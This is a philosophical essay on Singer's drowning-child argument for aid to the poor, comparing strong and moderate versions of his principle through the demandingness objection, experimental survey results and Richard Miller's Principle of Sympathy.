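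McKinsey's argument works only if the "something very bad" is the death of a particular person. We could instead count it as one more death from hunger, whoever the victim might be. McKinsey's own next case shows why this is reasonable. A ship is sinking with several hundred people on board, and I am nearby in a rowboat that can hold ten of them. No passenger can insist that I save her in particular, but I plainly have to save ten. McKinsey proposes a principle to fit this case. Among the things I could do without a substantially significant sacrifice, some have the best consequences, and I must do whatever those options have in common. In the shipwreck, every best option includes saving ten people, though not the same ten.

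McKinsey's main objection is that world hunger is more like a flood than a shipwreck. After a flood, some people have to pull victims from the water, but others have to treat injuries, house survivors or hold back the river, and nobody does wrong by choosing one job over another. Likewise, someone can reduce suffering by paying for medical research, looking after orphans or lobbying for the poor at home. McKinsey found it "implausible and unseemly" to accuse such people of wrongdoing for giving nothing to famine relief. He concluded that individuals have no duty specifically to the starving, though groups do. Suppose three people are drowning, and two people on the beach can either swim out and save one each or row a boat out together and save all three. They have a duty as a pair to take the boat.

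On McKinsey's account, an affluent person still has to help someone rather than keep her money for trivial purchases. His principle also gives her less choice than his flood example suggests, because it directs her to the options with the best consequences. If a dollar spent on food or bednets prevents more suffering than a dollar spent on lobbying, she must spend it on food or bednets. McKinsey replied that it was far from self-evident that famine relief did the most good. That is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between donors, since some people can do more good with their skills than with their money.

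### Do we have any duty to help?

Libertarians can reject the judgement the argument starts from. Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, held that affluent people who have done the starving no wrong owe them nothing as a matter of justice, though he thought well of charity. As David Miller explains the reasoning behind such views, everyone has a duty not to interfere with others, but duties to do things for them arise only from particular transactions, such as signing a contract or becoming a lifeguard. On this account, it is puzzling that a passer-by who has done nothing of the kind should acquire an enforceable duty just by taking a certain path. Lord Reid, a British judge, doubted that "mere accidental propinquity" could create a legal duty, though he conceded that there might be a moral one.

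If our only duty is to do no harm, the passer-by may walk on, or even, as in the study guide's version, sit down and eat popcorn while the child drowns. Most people find that obscene, and few will want to accept it in order to keep their money. A libertarian who does accept it is consistent, and an argument that begins from the duty to rescue can't persuade him.

A milder libertarian can separate what is wrong from what others may enforce. According to Miller, Judith Thomson is among the philosophers who may think it morally reprehensible to ignore the child, even though the child has no right to be saved. Miller disagrees, and thinks a non-swimmer may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if the swimmer won't help a drowning bather. The moderate principle doesn't settle this dispute, because it is about what we ought to do. A person can accept it while denying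 that the state, or anyone else, may force people to give.

### What can experiments add?

If the drowning child case is evidence for Singer's principle, it matters which features of a case people's judgements respond to. In *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) studied nearness together with the means available for helping. If people feel less obliged to help distant strangers, that alone would not show that they disagree with Singer about distance, because they may doubt that their help would work.

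*Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer, 2025) presents a survey by two master's students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel. They asked 630 people online to imagine a child with a life-threatening kidney problem who needed either one of the participant's kidneys or a third of the participant's income for two years. The child was either an acquaintance or a stranger, and lived in the same neighbourhood, the same federal state or a far-away country in the Global South. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting scenarios.

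| Comparison | Result | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney or money | More people would give a kidney | 5.62 (p < 0.05) |
| Neighbourhood or federal state | No significant difference | 0.03 (p > 0.1) |
| Federal state or far-away country | Fewer would give to the far-away child | 7.61 (p < 0.01) |
| Acquaintance or stranger | No significant difference | 3.41 (p > 0.05) |

The students concluded that willingness to help falls with distance. But willingness did not fall between the neighbourhood and the rest of the state, which suggests that something other than distance made the difference, such as the child's nationality or doubts about whether the money would arrive. The effect was also small. If the groups were about equal in size, the correlation between the child's location and people's answers was only about 0.13. The result for acquaintances nearly reached the usual threshold for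 significance, so it is weak evidence that knowing the child doesn't matter.

The survey is less informative about duty, because the published results cover only whether people would donate, although the students also asked whether someone in that situation should. Both sacrifices were plainly significant, so the moderate principle would not require either. People also tend to be more generous in hypothetical cases than in real life, as the students noted when they compared the answers with the small number of actual organ donors.

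In *Confronting Consumers' Complicity*, Flade, Messer and Imhoff tested the effect of causal involvement in a harm, a feature closer to the libertarian view. They compared people who buy sweatshop-made products with uninvolved bystanders, in a reanalysis of five exploratory studies with 1,460 participants and in two preregistered experiments with 778 and 528. When participants judged other people in the abstract, they rated buyers' duty to support the workers moderately higher than bystanders'. This suggests that people think contributing to a harm strengthens the duty to help, but not that they think bystanders have no duty.

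Singer could set all of this aside in 1972 because he was using the pond only to illustrate his principle. He wrote that how people actually judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". But if someone uses the pond as evidence, and our judgement that the passer-by must wade in counts in favour of the principle, then our judgement that donations are optional counts against it, unless there is more reason to distrust the second judgement. Mistaken beliefs about charities would be such a reason. But Sterri and Moen cite survey evidence that most people think saving a life costs much less than it does even through the best charities, and people still give little, so overestimating the cost can't be what stops them.

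A survey cannot settle whether a feature that affects our judgements ought to affect them. Chappell makes this point against Slote by supposing that human empathy turned out to be stronger towards members of one's own race. We would treat that as a bias to correct, not as a guide to whom we should help. To decide whether giving weight to nearness or visibility is a similar bias, we need an argument about why it should matter, such as those Kamm and Miller offer.

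## Do the qualifiers keep the principle from demanding too much?

A reader can agree that the drowning child case supports a duty to give and still object to how much that duty requires. According to the demandingness objection, a moral principle is false, or at least doubtful, if it requires too much of people. Critics have raised this objection mainly against the strong principle. The moderate principle never requires anyone to sacrifice anything morally significant, but this answers the objection only on some interpretations of "morally significant."

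### What would be too much?

The usual complaint is about how much people would have to sacrifice. *Give Till It Hurts?* (Noggle, 2009) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who describes consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, as requiring people to do as much good as they can "no matter what the sacrifice to themselves". The strong principle requires slightly less, since we need only prevent bad things, but it doesn't limit the sacrifice either. If the harm is bad enough, even the loss of a career or a limb is not of comparable importance.

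A duty can also leave people too little control over their own lives. In an example from Davis (2024), Jeff is considering a $4 purchase at an apple orchard. If he must keep giving for as long as his money would do more good elsewhere, the purchase is wrong. Going without it would be a tiny loss, but the duty would determine even how he may spend his afternoon. Cullity uses "breadth" for how far a moral theory reaches into ordinary life. Koltonski calls the extreme case "domination by duty", in which a person's own projects no longer have any independent influence on her decisions. A doctor who loves relief work might lose little happiness if duty required her to do nothing else, but still have no say in how she spends her days.

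The last complaint is that the strong principle leaves no room for generosity beyond duty. Someone who gives half her income to famine relief has probably done only part of what it requires. In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg (2010) reports that her students readily agree that it would be wrong to let the child in the pond drown, but are often reluctant to say that the passer-by has a duty to save it. She suspects that some of them see the word "duty" as the first step towards a far too demanding morality.

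### Giving to the point of marginal utility

A donor might stop once further gifts would cause serious suffering at home. Singer mentions this possibility, but the strong principle seems to require giving until the point of marginal utility, where another gift would cause as much suffering as it relieved.

The invented example from the fourth section shows how much a donor might have to give before she could stop. The woman spends $60,000 a year, and her welfare is the natural logarithm of her spending. Suppose the people she could help live on $1,000 a year and the same scale applies to them. Giving up a dollar lowers her welfare by about 1/60,000, and receiving it raises theirs by about 1/1,000, which is sixty times as much. If there are so many poor people that her gifts hardly change their average income, she has to keep giving until she too is living on $1,000. If delivery uses up half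 of every dollar, she can stop at $2,000. This agrees with Singer's estimate that a donor would end up about as poor as a refugee.

The exceptions Singer allowed, both to this and to the duty of full-time relief work, were practical. People who wear themselves out become less effective, so they may rest. A whole country might raise less by giving away 40 percent of its national product than by giving 25 percent, if the larger share slowed the economy enough. In both cases, the reason to hold back is that doing so helps the victims more.

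Singer wrote only that "it may not follow" that the moderate principle goes this far. He could have said that it doesn't. The argument for giving depends on the premise that destitution is very bad. Anyone who accepts this about refugees must accept it about the donor's own children, and a very bad result for them is surely morally significant. A ruined career or a broken family is also morally significant on any ordinary view.

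This answers the complaint about cost, provided we count the donor's sacrifices together. It also leaves room for generosity, because a person who gives past the point of significant loss does more than the principle requires. The complaint about control is harder to answer. If we judge each purchase separately, Jeff's apple is insignificant and he must give it up, just as he must under the strong principle. If we judge the total, he must give up a certain amount but can choose which spending to cut, without having to justify this particular apple.

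### Too weak or too strong?

Fishkin showed that a duty to make minor sacrifices becomes a duty to make heroic ones when enough people need help. Noggle turns this into a dilemma, because a principle weak enough to avoid that result would let us refuse even minor sacrifices, and so would hardly ever require us to help anyone.

Samuel Scheffler tried to find a middle position by letting each person give extra weight to her own interests. Noggle tests this with the example of a man whose lifelong dream is to play the guitar. The lessons cost $5,000, and the dream matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight. Treating trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the money could save the sight of 2,500 people. To justify the lessons, the man must count his own interests as 10,000 times as important as other people's. But a person allowed to give his interests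 that much weight could also refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire about to destroy a stranger's uninsured $10,000 car.

The moderate principle avoids this result because it doesn't use a multiplier. If giving up a lifelong dream is a significant loss, the principle doesn't require it. A dollar is not a significant loss, so the man must buy the water, at least if losing the car would be very bad for its owner. The fixed limit has a disadvantage, though, because the dream would excuse him even if the money could save the sight of 2.5 million people. The principle also solves only half of the dilemma, because a long series of one-dollar duties could still take everything he has.

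What happens then depends on how we combine the readings of "morally significant" with the two ways of counting sacrifices.

| What counts as significant | Judging each sacrifice alone | Judging sacrifices together |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss that counts at all (any-weight) | Almost no duty | Almost no duty |
| Only weighty losses (importance) | Nearly everything, if the gifts are small | A substantial but limited amount |
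| Whatever the giver sincerely thinks matters (own-standards) | Anything from nothing to nearly everything | Anything from nothing to nearly everything |

Only the importance reading combined with the cumulative reading results in a moderate and stable demand. The amount a donor must give doesn't fall to zero just because she would enjoy a new coat, and it doesn't rise when another million people need help or when she splits her gift into smaller ones. The limit should be a rate of loss she can sustain, for the reasons given in the discussion of how long to go on counting. Its exact level remains vague, but the uncertainty is now about how much a loss matters to a life, which people can discuss sensibly.

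Noggle objects to any such limit. Suppose Alice has already given as much as morality can require, and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. A theory with a limit seems to let her walk on. Cullity suggested that she could save the child and give less to charity next year, but Noggle replies that this assumes she gives in instalments. She might instead have given a large inheritance to UNICEF, worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years, or been a firefighter whose injuries in a rescue permanently deprived her of much that makes life good.

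A limit on the rate of giving handles the inheritance case, because Alice's past generosity doesn't reduce what she can spare now. It doesn't so easily handle the case of the firefighter, whose losses continue. But the moderate principle doesn't imply that she may ignore the child. It identifies some cases in which people must help and leaves the rest open, so the duty to wade in could have another source. The cap is a problem only for someone who thinks the principle covers everything we owe to strangers.

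Woollard (2022) supplies such a source in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. She distinguishes a duty to contribute regularly to ongoing need from a duty to make substantial sacrifices in a crisis that involves us personally, for example because we are nearby or the only possible rescuer. Past donations don't cancel the duty in a crisis, although a person who faces one crisis after another may eventually say that she has done enough.

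Noggle proposes dropping the cap and requiring people to make the welfare of others one of the central projects of their lives. A mountaineer who has climbed three of his six chosen peaks may rest. But if he won't wade into a pond to pick up a lost necklace whose reward would pay for his next expedition, we will doubt that he still cares about climbing. Similarly, Alice can't claim to care about other people's welfare if she leaves the child to drown. Noggle suggests that for a moderately affluent person something like a tithe might meet this standard, and he accepts that the standard gives no precise figure.

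### What if other people don't give?

The duty is heavy largely because so few people share it. In 1971, £5 each from 80 million people would have covered what the refugees still lacked. Singer's answer to the £5 argument was that a person would owe only £5 if everyone gave, but not everyone does.

If everyone expects others to give nothing, everyone ought to give a great deal, and the fund will then receive far more than it can use, which may seem absurd. Singer replied that this could happen only if people gave at about the same time without knowing what the others were doing. Otherwise those who give later can see how much the fund still needs, and those who expect others to contribute can give less. A person therefore owes less the more others give.

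Liam Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, rejected the second half of this. His Compliance Condition is that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person because she expects others to comply less. We must each do as much good as we can, but need never sacrifice more than we would have to if everyone did their part. In a later book, Murphy argued that complaints about excessive demands do little more than endorse the status quo. In his view, the real fault of the utilitarian principle is its unfairness to the people who obey it, because they have to make up for those who don't.

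The obvious reply is that a drowning child's claim on a passer-by seems no weaker when other bystanders do nothing. Arneson (2004), in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, found no satisfying reason to limit the duty on grounds of fairness, self-respect or a permission to favour oneself. Noggle reports an example that Arneson used against Murphy. A hundred people are drowning, and Mel and ninety-nine others are standing beside a hundred life preservers. Mel throws one, and nobody else does. If she has to do only her fair share, she may now stop and let the other ninety-nine people drown.

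Murphy is right that the others have treated Mel unfairly. But Mel's complaint is against them, and the people in the water have done nothing to lose their claim on her help. The example is persuasive partly because throwing another life preserver is so easy. If each throw cost her a month's wages, we would be much more inclined to think she had done enough.

On the cumulative reading, the moderate principle can require a person to give more when others fail to give, but it limits how much more. Suppose that her share would be $300 a year if everyone gave, and that she would lose something significant only after giving $5,700. Murphy's condition lets her stop at $300 even if others give nothing. The strong principle requires her to keep giving to the point of marginal utility if nobody else helps. Under the moderate principle, she must give more than $300 when others don't give their share,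 but she may stop at $5,700.

Other people's behaviour also affects how much a sacrifice hurts. Lichtenberg points out that above a certain minimum our needs depend on what those around us have. A family needs a car where everyone else drives and the buses are poor, and in Adam Smith's day a respectable person needed a linen shirt. She concludes that the enormous sacrifices in Singer's essay would feel much smaller if everyone made them together. This has an odd consequence for the moderate principle, since a person can give away less before losing anything significant in a selfish society, where the need is greater, than in a generous one.

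### Should a moral code suit ordinary people?

The argument for a modest public code, which Singer attributed to Sidgwick and Urmson, depends on what ordinary people will accept. Singer thought this varies with what those around them expect. Where people regard a rich man who gives 5 percent of his income as very generous, a proposal to give away half will sound absurd. The same proposal might seem narrow-minded in a society that thought nobody should have more than enough while others have less than they need.

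Brad Hooker has developed a modern version. On his theory, rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. Teaching a code takes effort, and teaching a saintly one to people with ordinary attachments would take so much that a milder code does more good overall. Woollard quotes the rule that Hooker thinks the best code would contain, which says that people should help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to a significant cost, assessed "aggregately not iteratively". This is the cumulative reading. Hooker admits that letting people stop there can seem "counterintuitively mean", but he sees no other way to keep morality from being outrageously demanding.

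Singer's distinction between what we should require of others and what we ourselves ought to do does not answer Hooker, who thinks the best public code settles both. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, gives two better replies. First, people have learned very demanding codes before. Buddhist novices study an ethics that denies the existence of a lasting self, and whole societies have taught their members to accept human sacrifice or suicide attacks, and it is not obvious that this took great effort. Second, Hooker's explanation looks like the wrong kind. If it is permissible to spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass instead of helping the neighbours, it would be strange if that were because a rule against it is hard to teach.

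Lichtenberg accepts that demandingness matters, but does not rely on a theory of the best code. She starts from the slogan that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can have a duty to run a mile in two minutes, but it is much less clear whether she could run one in eight, because she has never trained for it. Since there is no sharp line between the impossible and the very difficult, she thinks a morality for guiding action has to consider what we can reasonably expect of people. That also depends on their circumstances. In an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they were late, 10 percent offered help, compared with 63 percent of those with a little time to spare.

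Lichtenberg nevertheless begins her account of aid with the premise that it is wrong not to relieve another person's suffering if we can do so without significant cost to ourselves. She calls this "more certain than any theory or argument designed to prove it". The premise is very nearly the moderate principle, but broader, because it does not require the suffering to be very bad. She doubts there is a correct answer to how much we owe, but thinks it safe to say that people with incomes above $100,000 are normally obliged to give at least a few percent.

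If Sidgwick and Urmson are right that an overly demanding moral code makes people less likely to follow basic rules, their argument supports teaching the moderate principle rather than the strong one. Few people will abandon the rule against murder because they are told to give up things they admit hardly matter.

### Is it a fault to demand a lot?

Singer could not see why his conclusion about full-time relief work should count against his position rather than against "our ordinary standards of behavior". He thought very few people would do everything they ought to do, because most are self-interested, but he did not take this as evidence that they ought to do less. To show that his view would not always have seemed extraordinary, he quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in "superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor. He allowed that in normal times things may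 go better if each of us is mainly responsible for our own life, but he regarded this as a rule of convenience, "swept aside by the extreme evil of people starving to death".

Goodin (2009), in *Demandingness as a Virtue*, adds that a morality can demand too little as well as too much. In passages Lichtenberg quotes, Goodin argues that we should settle what people are due before asking whether it will be hard to provide. If we fit morality to what people are prepared to do, "bad behaviour, if sufficiently common, is self-excusing". Lichtenberg grants the danger, but replies that although we shouldn't accept just any account of human nature, we can't ignore human nature altogether.

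Another difficulty is that the objection counts only some people's losses. Sobel (2007) illustrates this with a case that *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* also discusses. Joe has two good kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. A theory that requires Joe to donate seems very demanding, but nobody calls a theory demanding for letting him refuse, though Sally would then lose far more. To count his loss and not hers, we must already believe that the losses a theory requires matter more than those it allows. Sobel concludes that the objection can't justify that belief.

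Brian Berkey's *Against Moderate Morality* (2012) attacks the middle ground more directly by separating two claims that its defenders usually hold together. Moderation about principles is the claim that people need not always give everyone's interests equal weight. Moderation about demands is the claim that, in circumstances like ours, morality requires little more than common sense supposes. Accepting the first can require rejecting the second. Most defenders of the middle ground agree that a just society would guarantee everyone a sufficient minimum, and Berkey argues that we share a duty to bring that about. He doubts that the super-rich could plausibly bear almost all of the cost, so typical well-off people would still have to sacrifice far more than they do.

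The moderate principle fits the first claim well, since it lets people protect anything significant in their own lives. It doesn't guarantee the second when there is so much need in the world.

We judge that large moral demands are too large mostly by intuition. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, argues that the intuitions behind moderate views such as Scheffler's and Richard Miller's are unreliable. Braddock (2013) reaches a similar verdict by examining what causes people to find a moral demand excessive. Affluent people also have a personal stake in how much morality demands, which is a reason for extra care. To find the limit of her duty, someone has to judge which losses are "morally significant" first and accept whatever total results, rather than work backwards from the sum she is willing to give.

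York (2024) argues in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* that common-sense morality may be demanding too. York thinks we should judge a moral theory by what it would require in other possible worlds as well as in ours. Common-sense morality requires little of most people partly because they seldom come across a drowning child. If they came across one constantly, the ordinary duty of rescue could take up their whole lives. On the cumulative reading, the moderate principle does better on this test because its limit on sacrifice holds however many people need help.

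Settling whether it is a fault in a principle to demand too much would not refute the moderate principle. If it is a fault, the moderate principle can avoid it. If it isn't, there is one less reason to reject the strong principle, but anyone who accepts the strong principle must also accept the moderate one.

### A duty that takes over a life

Koltonski thinks both sides are partly right, since people are entitled to lives of their own but may have a duty to help others that leaves no room for such lives. In that case, the institutions that allowed so much need have wronged the helpers too.

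He supports this with the political theorist Michael Walzer's account of aggressive war. A man who volunteers to defend his country against an unjust invasion has to leave his home, his family and his work. The invaders have wronged him before any fighting starts, because they have put him under a duty that takes over his life. But it remains his duty, and if he had no such duty, we couldn't explain how they have wronged him.

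Some philosophers would deny that rich people can be victims here. Thomas Pogge argues that the better-off harm the poor by upholding unjust global institutions. Koltonski answers that an ordinary affluent person is responsible for only a very small part of that injustice, but the resulting duty could take over her whole life.

If he is right, "I have my own life to live" does not by itself prove that a duty has a limit, because the entitlement may be a claim against governments and not against the people who need help. A defender of the moderate principle therefore needs a further argument to show that we may stop helping once our losses become significant. The principle itself doesn't need that argument, because it claims only that we must help until then.

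## Does ordinary morality permit luxuries that the principle forbids?

The moderate principle requires people to give only until they would sacrifice something morally significant, but even this may be more than most people think they owe. Richard Miller (2004), in *Beneficence, Duty and Distance*, attacks the principle on this ground, calling it the Principle of Sacrifice. He says it leads to the "radical conclusion" that everyone has a duty to buy no luxuries or frills and to use the savings to help people in dire need. Singer thought he had reached his conclusions from premises that ordinary people accept, but Miller replies that Singer has misread ordinary morality. According to Miller, ordinary morality condemns filling vast closets with designer clothes while others wear rags, but it permits an occasional luxury.

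Miller's objection to the principle, as Mitchell reports it, is that its demands add up. Hardly any single luxury is morally significant, so someone who applies the principle to each purchase must give up every luxury for the rest of her life, along with any goal that needs one. The "loss imposed by enduring commitment to the principle" therefore matters even though no one purchase matters much. This objection assumes that we weigh each sacrifice separately. If we weigh them together, a lifetime without luxuries may well be a significant loss, and then the principle doesn't require it. How much Miller would still disagree with someone who reads the principle this way depends on what he would put in its place.

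### Equal respect without equal concern

Miller holds that a choice is wrong if and only if nobody who respected all people equally could have made it in the circumstances. Equal respect doesn't require equal concern. A man can respect his neighbour's daughter as much as his own and still care far more about what happens to his own.

Mitchell collects several of Miller's examples. Miller would rescue his daughter from a burning building even if that meant leaving behind a surgeon with exceptional life-saving skills. A doctor may leave an exhausting job in an inner-city emergency room for a suburban dermatology practice to see more of his family, even if society would gain more if he stayed. And a parent may pay for an excellent college instead of a cheaper, worse one, rather than send the difference to Oxfam. In Miller's view, none of these people thinks some lives are worth more than others.

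Singer (2004) describes his map of moral obligation as "flat". He accepts partiality towards family and friends to the extent that it makes things go better overall. In a 2003 debate with Miller at Cornell University, he said that he too would save his daughter, though he was not sure he could justify it.

This disagreement matters much more for the strong principle than for the moderate one. A parent who accepts the moderate principle can care a thousand times more about his daughter than about a stranger, because he needs only enough concern for the stranger to give up things that hardly matter. Miller agrees that equal respect requires at least this. He says "fear of trivial expected costs to oneself" is no excuse for not helping, since a person who acted on it would treat other people's lives as less important than her own.

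The idea of equal respect is not very precise. Slater (2021) remarks in *Miller's Tale* that someone could satisfy it by respecting nobody. He takes it to mean that no person's interests are more valuable in themselves than another's, and that other people's goals matter to them as ours matter to us. That rules out a government policy of valuing one culture above the rest, but it doesn't determine how much anyone should give.

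### The Principle of Sympathy

Miller answers that question with the Principle of Sympathy, which concerns how strongly a person is disposed to respond to need, not what she does on a particular occasion. Her disposition must be so strong that any stronger one would carry a significant risk of worsening her life, assuming she also met her other responsibilities, including those to her dependents. It does not need to be any stronger.

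The principle depends on what counts as worsening a person's life. On the definition Robson quotes, giving more does so if it leaves her without adequate resources to pursue, "enjoyably and well", a worthwhile goal that she intelligently identifies with and could not readily give up. Such a goal is a basic interest that gives point to her particular choices and plans, and she might mention it if asked what sort of person she is. A "significant risk" is a nontrivial chance that her life as a whole will be worse than it would otherwise be.

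Minor disappointments don't count as worsening a life. Some readers will say that a slightly worse coat does worsen a life, though only by very little. Slater notes that Miller doesn't argue with them, but invites them to take the principle to mean *significantly* worsening a life.

People with the same disposition can act differently: if a stranger collapses in the street, a bystander with medical training will treat him, while one without it will call for help. People also express a disposition through personal policies, such as buying good clothes only on sale. Because we so easily become less sensitive to other people's needs than we should be, Miller advises us to pass up a luxury unless there is a special reason to buy it, and to donate the money "now". Mitchell distrusts giving on impulse and would have people draw up a budget of their obligations at regular intervals, away from both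 the charity's appeal and the child's request for the latest fashion.

The Principle of Sympathy seems to let a passer-by leave the child in the pond if wading in would make him miss a flight to an appointment that will make or break his career, since missing it would worsen his life. That seems wrong, so Miller adds a Principle of Nearby Rescue. We must help someone close by who is in imminent danger of severe harm, unless the rescue would involve wrongdoing, serious physical harm to ourselves or a grave risk of some other loss about as serious as the victim's. He thinks nobody who respects everyone equally could reject this rule in advance, because any of us might need rescuing and very few of us will ever lose much by rescuing someone else. He limits it to people nearby partly because we have a strong impulse to help them, and partly because a rule about nearness makes clear who should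 act while there is still time.

This makes Miller's morality stricter than the moderate principle in one respect. A ruined career is a significant loss, so the moderate principle doesn't require the passer-by to miss the flight, but Nearby Rescue does.

### Shirts, stereos, restaurants and a daughter's clothes

Miller's luxuries are modest. Robson describes a person who buys expensive shirts only occasionally and on sale. When she sees a shirt that doesn't fit this policy, she donates to Oxfam instead, but she may buy the next one that does. On the importance reading of "morally significant", giving up a single shirt is a trivial sacrifice, even if the shirt is discounted, so she must give it up if we judge that sacrifice alone. If we add her sacrifices together, she may buy the shirt as long as she gives enough over the year, just as Jeff may buy his apple at the orchard.

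Miller also lets people buy decent stereo equipment to listen to their favourite musicians. Someone who buys a cheap stereo instead loses only the difference in sound quality. For a casual listener this loss is trivial, and Miller's own principle doesn't protect her purchase either, since she could readily give up an interest she barely has. For a devoted listener, years of poor sound may be a weighty loss. The importance reading can then permit the purchase even if we judge it alone, because one stereo affects every evening she spends listening to it.

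Fine food is a better example of how repetition matters. Mitchell quotes Miller's remark that "fairly frequent disappointment" at the table doesn't ruin the goal of eating well. A person with this goal has a worse life only if she can "hardly ever afford" an interesting and delicious restaurant meal. No single dinner is morally significant, so on the act-by-act reading she can never eat out while the money could save someone. But Mitchell observes that a lifetime of poor meals probably has moral importance, in which case even the moderate principle doesn't demand that sacrifice.

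The most disputed example concerns Miller's daughter. He supposes that her goal is to show her aesthetic sense in how she dresses and to enjoy other people's response to it. If he bought her only neat, warm, plain clothes and donated the savings, he could prevent the deaths of several other children. He thinks it is permissible for him to buy the clothes she likes, because doing so shows how much he values his relationship with her. He says this doesn't commit him to the "horrendous view" that a Malian child's life matters less than his daughter's. He even says that plain clothing is "not so different" from a mediocre college in how bad it is for a typical child.

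Mitchell finds that comparison hard to accept. He thinks a good education matters far more than a wardrobe, and suspects that Miller is describing how parents usually spend their money, not what they believe is right. But he sees a difference between choosing plain clothes for oneself and imposing them on a child, so he doesn't reject Miller's conclusion altogether.

The moderate principle can recognise that difference too. If a parent owes his daughter some support for her interests, failing to provide it would wrong her, and having to wrong someone is surely a morally significant sacrifice. But if second-hand clothes would serve her style almost as well, neither principle justifies buying an expensive wardrobe, since on Miller's definition she would have adequate resources without one. The two principles can disagree only about a girl whose style really depends on expensive clothes.

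### Expensive tastes

Miller accepts that his principle requires less of people whose goals cost more. He borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of Louis, who lives for the ultra-refined enjoyment of food and drink. Nobody has to help Louis pay for this, but he may spend his own money on it and give little or nothing.

Slater argues that this makes the principle too weak. He imagines a woman whose goal is to visit every capital city in the world. The principle permits her to take an extended trip around South East Asia costing tens of thousands of dollars, even though the money could treat more than 5,000 people for neglected tropical diseases for a year. Miller warns people not to inflate "what merely frustrates" into something that worsens their lives, but Slater thinks that giving up travel really would worsen some travellers' lives. The example also works if she spends millions.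 People who have always been able to afford such tastes are the most likely to develop them, so the principle excuses the people who could give the most.

Robson objects to similar cases, such as a gourmand who eats a fifty-dollar steak every night and a collector who spends millions on classic cars. He thinks "worthwhile" is the wrong test. Almost any harmless goal is worthwhile on its own, but someone deciding whether to fund it has to compare it with what else the money could do.

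Slater's most extreme example is Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire famous for her meanness. If she enjoyed being a villain, and a kinder disposition would have spoiled this for her, then it seems that Miller's principle could not have required her to be kinder. This case is the least convincing, because cruelty is hardly a worthwhile goal. Slater replies that any limit on which goals count would need a contentious theory of the good life, and that Miller himself warned against "puritanical" limits. But excluding cruelty doesn't require excluding good restaurants. Louis is the harder case for Miller, who accepts that refined eating is worthwhile and draws the conclusion himself.

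The moderate principle doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because on the importance reading too, the significance of a loss depends partly on what the thing means to its owner. But Miller's disposition "need not be any more demanding than this", so his principle implies that Louis has done enough, whereas the moderate principle leaves open what he owes if his loss would be significant. Someone who thinks Louis ought to give anyway can therefore accept the moderate principle but not Miller's.

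### Worse than what?

Slater also objects that Miller's principle is ambiguous about what a worse life is being compared with. Miller's wording, "worse than it would otherwise be", suggests comparing the future a person can expect if she gives with the one she can expect if she doesn't. But "otherwise" might mean either giving nothing or continuing to give the usual amount.

Slater gives the example of Noah, who earns a modest income, donates 10 percent of it and has a passion for good whisky. If Noah gave nothing, he could buy an extra bottle every month and develop his palate. Compared with that future, his donations arguably make his life worse, so he may cut them, and Slater suspects that most people could make the same case. If we instead compare Noah's life with how it will go at his present level of giving, his duty depends on a habit he happens to have, and someone who has always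 been generous gets less credit than someone who has never given.

Other comparisons are worse. If Noah need not give so much that he falls behind people with similar incomes, nobody has to give as long as nobody else does. If we compare people with how well off they were before giving, a young socialite who has inherited several houses but earns nothing may owe nothing, because her standard of living will probably fall anyway. A poor man who works his way up would have to give away everything that raised him above his starting point.

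Miller's definition of worsening answers part of this. Under that definition, the test is whether Noah has adequate resources to pursue his goal enjoyably and well, and he can have them without the extra bottle. "Adequate" is vague, though no vaguer than "morally significant". The cumulative reading also needs a baseline, as Slater points out about any view that compares ways our lives could go. The obvious baseline is what the giver would have had if she had given nothing. Noah does lose something by that standard, but a dozen bottles a year is not much.

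Slater also thinks that Miller's principle, which reduces Louis's duty because his goal is expensive, treats unlucky people too harshly. Sally grows up in relative poverty, works hard and is surprised by every promotion. Since she never expects to afford the goals she cares about, she doesn't think that giving more would endanger them, so she concludes that she must give a great deal. This makes it harder for her to rise. Miller could say that Sally's duty depends on what she should reasonably expect, not on what she does expect. Slater answers that people who get used to austerity seldom come to identify with more expensive goals, even attainable ones, so Sally's modest expectations still increase her duty.

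Arthur's test of long-term happiness has much the same fault, and so does the importance reading if a loss is significant only when the giver minds it. One remedy is to count lost opportunities as well. If Sally's donations make her lose the chance to get a degree or own a home, she has given up something significant even if she had stopped hoping for either.

### What would the two views require in practice?

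For someone with ordinary tastes and a secure income, Miller's principle and the cumulative reading lead to similar lives. Both require more giving than is usual now, let people keep what matters most to them, and allow some luxuries.

They differ over what the money must be for. According to Robson, Miller thinks a donor doesn't have to favour the neediest people when she cares more about other worthy causes, and defends benefactors of opera and ballet. Robson replies with the example of a billionaire who spends millions on the welfare of frogs that are in no danger of extinction. A gift to the ballet usually prevents nothing very bad, so under the moderate principle it counts as spending on the donor's own interests, and she must still help people in desperate need until her losses become significant.

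Miller offers another reason to help poor people abroad. Affluent consumers benefit from low prices that desperate workers have little power to refuse, and he thinks consumers ought to use this gain to relieve those workers' disadvantages. According to Mitchell, Miller compares spending it on needy people at home to rushing past a toddler sinking into quicksand in order to visit a sick friend before visiting hours end. A person who gave only to the ballet would neglect this duty, but the duty comes from her relationship with the workers, not from the Principle of Sympathy.

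The two views also differ about emergencies. Miller thinks a good disposition will lead people to make much larger sacrifices than usual when a fire destroys the premises of their favourite charity or a catastrophe strikes on an unprecedented scale. The moderate principle sets the same limit on sacrifice however bad the harm is. Mitchell worries that Miller's distinction between emergencies and normal conditions leaves out the worst case, because extreme poverty kills thousands of people every day and so counts as normal.

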